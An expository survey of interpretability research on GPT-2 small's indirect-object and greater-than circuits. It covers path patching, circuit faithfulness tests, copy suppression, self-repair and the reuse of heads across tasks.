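The researchers used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched the routes from all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four the S-inhibition heads because the heads reduce attention to the subject. The heads' average attention from END to S2, the second "John", is 0.51.

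They could pass on two kinds of information. The first, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, is the name "John" itself, and it would make the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs. The second, the position signal, is the location of the first "John", and it would make the name movers avoid that location whatever name is there.

In ordinary sentences, both signals lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore ran the model on normal sentences but replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. The examples below illustrate the six kinds of sentence they used, for a model reading "Mary and John … John".

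| Names in the sentence that supplied the replacement | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom … Tom | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | reversed | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | reversed | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Alice … Tom | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 |
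| Mary and John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Replacing John's identity with an unrelated name reduces the logit difference by 31 per cent, and replacing it with Mary's reduces it by 50 per cent, but the model still prefers Mary on average. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer John, even though the token signal is still correct. Reversing both signals makes it prefer John nearly as strongly as it normally prefers Mary.

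The two effects roughly add up. Let *p* be 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is reversed, and let *t* be 1, 0 or −1 when the token signal is original, unrelated or reversed. The logit difference is then about

2.31*p* + 0.99*t*,

with a mean error of 7 per cent of the normal value. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity.

Wang and colleagues compare the position signal to a pointer, which in a computer program holds the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, and the name movers then read a name from a different position. On this account, the S-inhibition heads do not need to carry the name "Mary", because the name movers can read it directly from where it appears.

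### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" (S2), yet they pass on the location of the first. Some earlier head must have written that location into the residual stream at S2. The researchers next patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads that mattered, all active at S2.

Two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. To test whether they do this with repeated tokens in general, the researchers repeated sequences of 100 random tokens and measured how much each head attended from a token to its earlier copy. Both heads ranked among the model's top three on this measure, so the researchers named them duplicate-token heads.

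Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found another sign that head 3.0 compares whole tokens. They split each head's attention score into 64 terms, each comparing the two positions along one pair of directions. Head 3.0 used a wide range of terms, as expected if it has to check every part of a token's identity. Head 4.11, which finds the previous token, mostly used one term.

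The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". This is how induction heads behave. On the repeated random sequences, both heads attended to the right position and raised the logit of the token there. Path patching into their keys at "went" showed that they rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which had the highest scores in the model for attending to the previous token.

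In this circuit, the induction heads' output signals to the S-inhibition heads that "John" is repeated and where the name first appeared. In ordinary induction, the same heads would predict "went" after the second "John".

Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different subject in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The position signal therefore starts in the duplicate-token and induction heads. The token signal probably comes from the word "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads can read directly at S2.

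Three more heads affect the S-inhibition heads through their keys. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend weakly to the token after the first "John", and 0.10 attends to the first "John" and to tokens in between. The researchers called these heads fuzzy and suspect that they amplify the position signal. Head 0.10 detects repeated names in ordinary text but doesn't detect repeats in random tokens, so it is less general than 0.1 and 3.0.

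### Backup name movers

To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers knocked out all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Repeating the path patching with the three heads removed showed that other heads in the last layers were now writing the answer, and that head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, was increasing the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues chose eight heads that were not in another class and whose effect was above 2 per cent, and called them backup name movers. They admit that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. Four of the eight, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, already behaved much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, 11.2 favoured the subject, and 9.7 attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit. The researchers guessed that dropout, a training method that switches off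 random parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing heads.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | mark the position as coming after John |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | S2 | S1 | signal that John is repeated, and where he first appeared |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | token after S1 | signal the same by another route |
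| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turn the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raise Mary's logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lower Mary's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | replace the name movers if they are missing |

### One sentence from left to right

The researchers found the circuit from back to front, but the model runs it forwards. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

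1. At "Mary" and the first "John", the stream holds each token's identity and position. None of the 26 heads needs to do anything here.
2. At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and record that John came just before.
3. At "to the store", the circuit does nothing.
4. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 find the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 find "went", which now carries the mark that John came before it. All four write into the stream that this name is a repeat and where it first stood.
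5. At "gave a drink", the circuit again does nothing.
6. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy both signals into the stream.
7. Still at "to", the name movers in layers 9 and 10 form queries from that stream. The queries match poorly with John, so most of the attention goes to "Mary", and the name movers raise her logit. The negative name movers take some of this back.

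Each class of heads works at only one of the sentence's 14 token positions. The whole circuit uses 1.1 per cent of all pairs of head and position.

### What the pointer points to

Wang and colleagues found that the position signal did not encode the subject's absolute place in the sentence. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from sentences with longer openings, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. They expected the signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of John, but did not test this and listed it among the most interesting questions for later work.

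In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They removed the features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that mattered. All three respond to a repeated token, but they differ in whether the token's first mention came before or after "and".

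They then tested this without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of the attention layers containing the induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two mentions of the subject. They preserved only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". This kept 93 per cent of the average logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. Changing only the word "and" kept about 43 per cent when they used "alongside", 68 per cent with "plus", and 29 per cent with "including".

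So the position signal doesn't depend much on the names or on distance, but it does depend on the word "and". A general pointer to "the first name" or "the second name" should have survived replacing "and" with "alongside". The signal still carries some information without "and", so it is not purely a feature of that word. Wang and colleagues' templates could not have revealed this dependence because "and" joins the names in every one.

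Kissane and colleagues also found that "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. They followed one route, from layer 5 through head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. In "Mary and John … John", the signal lowers attention to the name after "and", John. In "John and Mary … John", it raises attention to the name after "and", Mary. The model gets the right answer in both cases, but in the second the head promotes the indirect object, in addition to any inhibition it does. The researchers estimate that about 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads have at least two unrelated functions, so the class names describe only what the heads do on this task.

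Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, give the most direct evidence that the signal is independent of the names. They used a standard decomposition to split the weights of each S-inhibition head into 64 parts, each of which writes along one fixed direction. They replaced the whole output of a head such as 8.10 with a multiple of one of these directions. Depending on how they scaled the direction, this shifted the attention of name mover 9.9 away from either the first name or the second. It worked on 200 sentences, half with each order of names. Because the replacement came from the weights rather than the sentence, it could not have contained any name.

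Their results also show that these directions are only part of the mechanism. When they patched the directions between minimally different sentences, the average logit difference between the two names fell by 97.5 per cent, almost to zero, but the model switched to the other name in only 35 per cent of cases.

### The stated rule and the circuit

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step rule: find all the names so far, drop any that occur more than once, and output the one that is left. In their account, duplicate-token heads find the repeats, S-inhibition heads drop them, and name movers output the remaining name. The rule predicts the model's answers on their sentences very well, but it describes the model's internal computation less exactly.

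Franco and Crovella measured the signal that name mover 9.9 responds to in its keys and found that it cleanly separated names from other words. They traced the features it depends on to very early layers. The model therefore seems to mark each position that holds a name, and the name movers respond to that mark directly. None of the heads found in the circuit makes a list of names.

The circuit reduces the name movers' attention to John rather than deleting him. Two signals add together to determine the size of the reduction, and the name movers still put only 0.59 of their attention on Mary. Weakening one signal makes the model prefer Mary by a smaller margin, whereas a program that carried out the rule would give the same result whether the evidence against John was strong or weak.

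The rule also covers sentences that the pointer may not be able to handle. In "Mary, Ann and John went to the store. Ann and John gave a drink to", dropping the repeated names leaves Mary, but a signal that distinguishes only the two sides of an "and" could not pick her out from three names. Merullo and colleagues tested something similar with prompts that list several objects, then repeat all but one in a different order, leaving the model to supply the missing one. GPT-2 small got 64 per cent right with three objects and did worse with longer lists.

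The S-inhibition heads were also active on this task and attended to the repeated objects. Scaling the direction from a single head could make the name mover head attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those between. When Merullo and colleagues varied the directions from three heads together, they found a region of values for each object. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the heads to the region for the right answer raised accuracy to 86 per cent with three objects and to about 51 per cent with eight, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The failures grew with the number of objects, which looks like limited capacity and is compatible with a symbolic account. But the model also had a strong bias towards the last object, which an operation that treats all objects alike should not have.

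Wang and colleagues also describe the task as outputting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In their templates, this rule gives the same answer as excluding the repeated name, because the subject of the last clause is always the repeated name. Telling the two rules apart would require sentences that also repeat the indirect object.

### What the researchers could not explain

The largest gap in the explanation of the heads is what directs the S-inhibition heads' attention. At the final "to", they have to find the second "John", and the researchers found no head with a significant direct effect on their queries. The fuzzy heads affect their keys, but that explains only part of the pattern. Franco and Crovella later explained another part by tracing the circuit on 256 sentences. They found that head 2.8, which is not among the 26, attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds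 S-inhibition head 8.6. This suggests that grammar, as well as repetition, helps direct these heads' attention, though Franco and Crovella did not work out what the signal from head 2.8 means.

The researchers left MLPs out of the circuit but kept them all running in their main experiments. Removing any one MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task without the later MLPs, and nobody had shown what those MLPs contribute. Removing only the first MLP also made the model prefer the wrong name. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes that layer as an extended embedding, which finishes looking up what each token is. After further training on the task, the first MLP was still the only one that contributed much by itself.

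The evidence for what several of the heads do comes from their attention patterns and the effects of patching them, not from their weights. Wang and colleagues wanted to check that the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and that their OV matrices copy position, but they ran out of time. They also did not work out how the induction heads come to signal a position.

It is also unclear how far the circuit extends to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads again wrote directly to the logits, but some of them did not attend to the two names. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda lists follow-up questions from Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers. According to Conmy, several models trained at Stanford seemed to do the task in the same way as each other, while GPT-Neo, a model the same size as GPT-2 small, did it by combining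 MLPs.

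## Tests of the indirect-object circuit and later corrections

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Each test compares values of *F*(*C*), the average logit difference between the right name and the subject's name when every head outside a set *C* is knocked out. For the whole model *M*, *F*(*M*) is 3.56.

### Three criteria for a circuit

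A circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

The gap for the 26 heads is 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of it. Because *F* is an average, the gap could be zero even if the circuit scored higher than the model on some sentences and lower on others.

A circuit can also score close to the full model while missing parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, joined by an OR, so that the logit difference is 3 if either one works and 0 otherwise. If *C*₁ alone is proposed as the circuit, it scores 3, the same as the model, and is therefore perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Knocking *C*₁ out of both the model and the proposed circuit reveals the omission. The model still scores 3 because it has *C*₂, while the proposed circuit has nothing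 left and scores 0.

The completeness criterion generalises this. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". Faithfulness is the special case in which *K* is empty.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could not test them all. They tried ten random sets and each whole class of heads, and all the scores were small. They then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The highest score was 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit also recovers 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence.) One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mixed classes like this, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

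The circuit therefore behaves like the model when it is intact or has lost a single class of heads, but not after every kind of damage. An algorithmic reading is supposed to predict what happens when someone changes the parts, so the worst-case gap of 3.09 is more worrying for that reading than the gap of 0.46, even though GPT-2 never normally runs with these particular heads missing.

Minimality guards against unnecessary heads. For every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other heads for which

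|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. The set *K* is there because of redundancy. In the OR example, removing part of *C*₁ changes nothing while *C*₂ is working, but matters a great deal once *C*₂ is gone. For S-inhibition head 8.10, the researchers first removed the other three S-inhibition heads, which left a logit difference of 1.01. Removing 8.10 as well lowered it to 0.24, a change worth 22 per cent of the model's normal score.

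Removing each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent. This is a lenient standard, since the researchers could choose a different set *K* of other heads to remove first in each case. Two of the backup name movers, 9.0 and 11.9, changed the score only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed other heads that write to the output.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative or fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the full 26-head circuit. This can happen because the gap compares total scores, so the effects of omitting heads that raise the score and heads that lower it can cancel out. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they used a greedy search to find the worst sets to remove, however, both circuits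 had similarly large incompleteness scores.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues' adversarial test distinguishes two rules that agree on all the original sentences: "drop the repeated name" and "drop the subject of the last clause". They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses, so both names occur twice. A model that dropped every repeated name would have no name left to predict, while one that dropped the last clause's subject would be unaffected.

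GPT-2 small did neither. It ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences, and its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control, the inserted sentence was about John instead, and the model ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

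In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences like these, with 200 prompts of each kind. They added a harder version in which Mary appears three times and John twice.

| Prompts | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model | Logit difference, extended circuit |
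|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

With a logit difference of 2.12, Mary is about eight times as probable as John. Nainani and colleagues say the model picks Mary about 89 per cent of the time, but this seems to be the same ratio written as a probability, so it is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' count of prompts. Even when Mary appears three times, the model prefers Mary on average, though a rule that drops the most frequent name would give John.

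More strangely, the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockouts. On the original sentences only the second "John" mattered, so the circuit's only paths into the duplicate-token heads start there. With the other paths knocked out, the information that Mary is also repeated never reaches the S-inhibition heads, so they suppress John every time. In the whole model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

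To find out what the model does, they restored paths from the extra mentions of Mary. Adding ten edges for each extra mention lowered the circuit's score to 0.77 and 0.79 of the model's on the two kinds of prompt, which made the circuit worse at the task but more like the model. They found no important new heads with path patching, so the model uses the same 26 heads throughout, and it still uses all 110 original edges.

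Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its heads do, but the rule that Wang and colleagues stated for it does not hold. The evidence better fits an account in which each repeated name produces a signal to suppress it, and John's signal is usually stronger, by a margin that shrinks every time Mary is mentioned again. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 contribute to this margin because they attend mostly to the second "John", even in the whole model. Nainani and colleagues do not explain how these heads tell the two repeated names apart.

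The model also does better when Mary comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends much more to whichever name came first. An operation that treated both names alike would not depend on their order. The graded, order-sensitive result is closer to Smolensky's soft constraints than to a program that deletes entries from a list.

### Preferring a name and writing it

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of 300 indirect-object prompts right, which seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues' original figure of 99.3 per cent.

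The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name had a higher logit than the subject's name, regardless of the logits of other words. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write its most probable continuation and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. If the model gives "the" a probability of 40 per cent, the right name 35 per cent and the subject's name 2 per cent, the first method counts a success and the second a failure. Such cases are not surprising, since the right name had an average probability of only 49 per cent in the original study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their figure as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues reported no accuracy of this kind. The two studies also used different sets of prompts, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

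Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report what the model wrote instead, but "gave the keys to" could easily be followed by "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, the model was failing to name a person at all, rather than naming the wrong one, and the logit difference between two names cannot detect that.

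The study also shows that a feature's label can mislead. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers looked for features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the task. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. When the researchers repeated the analysis on five random samples of prompts, the model failed on 75 to 93 per cent of the "keys" prompts in every sample, but this feature ranked first in only one. Under the three-step rule, the model outputs the remaining name whatever the object is, so the rule needs an exception to describe what GPT-2 writes, and the original metric could not reveal it.

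### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers curb overconfidence. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general job:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

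After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. By pushing "love" down, the head makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account for most of GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. When the researchers built a query from the model's prediction of a token, the best-matching key was that same token's for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary. The match was much less reliable when they built the query from the token's embedding, so the head does more than match copies of the current word.

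They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the account leaves out. They removed everything the head does except lowering the logits of tokens it attends to, and allowed it to do this only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Let *D*₁ be the average distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with this reduced head, and *D*₀ the same distance when the head's direct effect is removed altogether. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The share explained is

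1 − *D*₁/*D*₀,

which came to 76.9 per cent. The account does not predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

This corrects the earlier picture of the circuit. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted that name, so the label "negative name mover" reflects the test sentences more than what the head does. The original guess about confidence may still be partly right. Removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues say this could be a side effect. Copy suppression works on almost any token, which makes it a good candidate for an operation that ignores content. But it isn't part of the three-step rule, and on this task it makes the right answer less likely.

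### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. In an invented example, a name mover adds 2.0 to Mary's logit and a negative head responds by subtracting 0.8. Removing the name mover lowers Mary's logit by only 1.2, because the negative head has nothing left to suppress. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues removed name movers and measured how much more each later head then contributed to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total increase.

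The backup name movers account for much of the remaining compensation, through a different mechanism. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, and attend to it more when the name movers are missing. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit, most backup heads changed little, although the researchers had expected the mechanism to depend on that part. These heads must be responding to something else in the output, which the researchers did not identify.

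Wang and colleagues had attributed the backup heads to dropout during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and later MLPs that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. For middle layers, these changes offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

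This shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout explanation, but they studied a different model, a different task and whole layers rather than heads, so dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, though it was weaker there.

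Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single heads and ordinary text, mostly using a million tokens for each model. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the right token more strongly than before the head was removed.

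Part of self-repair is a side effect of normalization and doesn't require any component to have learned to act as a spare. Before computing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30 per cent of self-repair.

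They also found that the term "backup" is misleading. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no heads have been removed. They also start copying names when they receive the stream that the main name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and whichever comes first does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. Rushing and Nanda use the term "iterative inference hypothesis" for the broader idea that each layer improves a running guess at the answer. They also list evidence against it. Previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have replacements, and S-inhibition heads do not fit easily with the idea that layers repeat each other's work.

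Self-repair makes knockouts a poor measure of a head's importance, but Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery still mostly works. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, and partial repair will not hide them, though a borderline head could be misclassified.

Components can also cancel each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that its use of dropout may be the reason, which would be nearly the reverse of the original guess about backup heads. In the other families, knowing what a head writes may tell us less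 than it does in GPT-2, because the next layer may remove some of it.

### The same heads on another task

If the circuit handled only indirect objects, studying it would teach us little about the rest of the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for its heads in a task about colours. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. A solved example came first, to show the model what kind of answer to give. GPT-2 small did badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 medium and began by tracing the indirect-object circuit in that model.

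They found all the main classes of head in the larger model. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, its negative head helps with the task, because it attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit.

The colour circuit was similar. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" is repeated, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Among the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78 per cent) were shared. The colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads in place of the inhibition heads. These collect information from the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give.

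GPT-2 medium normally scored 49.6 per cent. It almost always chose one of the three listed colours, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent. As expected from the indirect-object circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours.

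This result shows that the connection between inhibition heads and movers works for colours as well as names, and for words that have not been repeated. A symbolic reading requires that kind of reuse. The result does not show that the model could solve the task by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. Without help, the model made poor use of the connection. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question reaches the inhibition heads too late, since the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. A program could call the same routine at any point, whereas a transformer's heads each run once, in a fixed order.

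It is hard to say how common such reuse is. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge having no exact way to measure overlap, and the 78 per cent depends on their threshold for counting a head as important. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites their work and that of Nainani and colleagues as evidence that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

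The same caution applies to the names of the heads. Tigges and colleagues (2024) described a head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as a previous-token head in its indirect-object circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The head may well attend to the previous token in the task's own sentences, but its name does not reliably predict what it does elsewhere.

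## Greater-than and addition: rules carried out by graded parts

An exact rule determines the right answer to an arithmetic problem. The parts of a transformer produce graded quantities that add together, like the two signals in the indirect-object circuit, so it is not obvious how they could follow such a rule. Comparing two years and adding two numbers are simple enough that researchers have been able to look inside models and see how they do it.

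### Predicting a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the circuit responsible, a year before Hanna's work on *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years in two, here "17" and "32", so the model only has to choose a two-digit token. The researchers generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns for things that last, such as "siege" and "marriage". If *s* is the last two digits of the start year and *y* is the predicted end year, the score is

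*P*(*y* > *s*) − *P*(*y* ≤ *s*).

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent, and its most probable end year was always valid. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few wars or sieges last longer than that. So even the outputs reflect both the rule and how long events tend to last.

The researchers corrupted each sentence by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, giving "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally raises the logits for years above 32 will then raise them for years above 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original sentence. They used these inputs for path patching, working backwards from the logits as Wang and colleagues had.

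The largest direct effects came from head 9.1 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. An MLP cannot read from earlier positions, so attention heads must supply the start year. Head 9.1 does this for MLP 9, and six heads in layers 5 to 8 do it for MLP 8. The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. When the researchers converted the heads' outputs to logits, the token that rose most was "32", a wrong answer. Two of the six heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. An induction head should copy "32" here because "32" followed the earlier "17". In this circuit, the copied token gives the MLPs the year to compare against.

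MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the other three MLPs. Corrupting its direct effect on the logits lowered performance by 14 per cent, while corrupting its effect on the later MLPs lowered it by 39 per cent.

The researchers then ran the model on corrupted sentences everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The model scored 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of its normal score. When they corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model preferred invalid years. The circuit later became a benchmark for methods that find circuits automatically.

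### How partial preferences make a cutoff

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and Hanna and colleagues patched the direct effect of each one. Most made almost no difference. None of the important ones computes greater-than, and there is a simple reason why none could. A neuron always writes the same vector, and its activation only scales that vector. If the start year is *s*, the neuron adds

*a*(*s*) · *v*(*y*)

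to the logit of end year *y*, where *a* is its activation and *v* its fixed preference among end years. Greater-than needs a cutoff that moves with *s*, but changing *a* cannot move the cutoff in *v*.

Several neurons can carry out the greater-than rule by adding their effects. In an invented example, three neurons each lower the logits of early end years by 1 and raise those of later ones by 1. Neuron A switches from lowering to raising between years 20 and 40, B between 40 and 60, and C between 60 and 80. Their activations depend on the start year, and the last four columns give the total they add to each end year's logit.

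| Start year | Activations of A, B, C | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3, 1, 0 | −4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 1, 3, 1 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |
| 70 | 0, 1, 3 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 4 |

Every total is positive for years after the start year and negative for years before it. But neuron A by itself doesn't follow the rule, because it raises 40 even when the start year is 50.

The real neurons are less regular. One of the ten most important boosts later years whatever the start year, and another contributes nothing when the start year is between about 10 and 50. The summed output of the top ten approximates greater-than, and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper version.

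It is less clear what the activations depend on. The heads' outputs and the MLPs' inputs arrange the start years in order along a curve, which looks like a number line that the MLPs could use. But removing the main dimensions of this arrangement hardly changed performance. Erasing all the information about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. The model may instead have learned which end years go with each start year. The experiment has only 97 possible two-digit starts, and Hanna and colleagues accept that the MLPs could be working as a lookup table.

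### Where the circuit transfers and where it misfires

The circuit also works on prompts that are not about duration. On "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", the original circuit recovered 88.9 per cent of the model's performance. On prompts about an event that "started in" one year "and ended in" another, it recovered 98.8 per cent. On prompts with a rising list of numbers, it recovered only 67.8 per cent, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3 per cent.

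The greater-than circuit is also active when it should not be. If a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the next number should be at most 32, but GPT-2 small still gives higher probability to larger numbers, and it uses the same circuit to do so. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where greater-than would help, the model repeats 32 and relies on different heads and MLPs.

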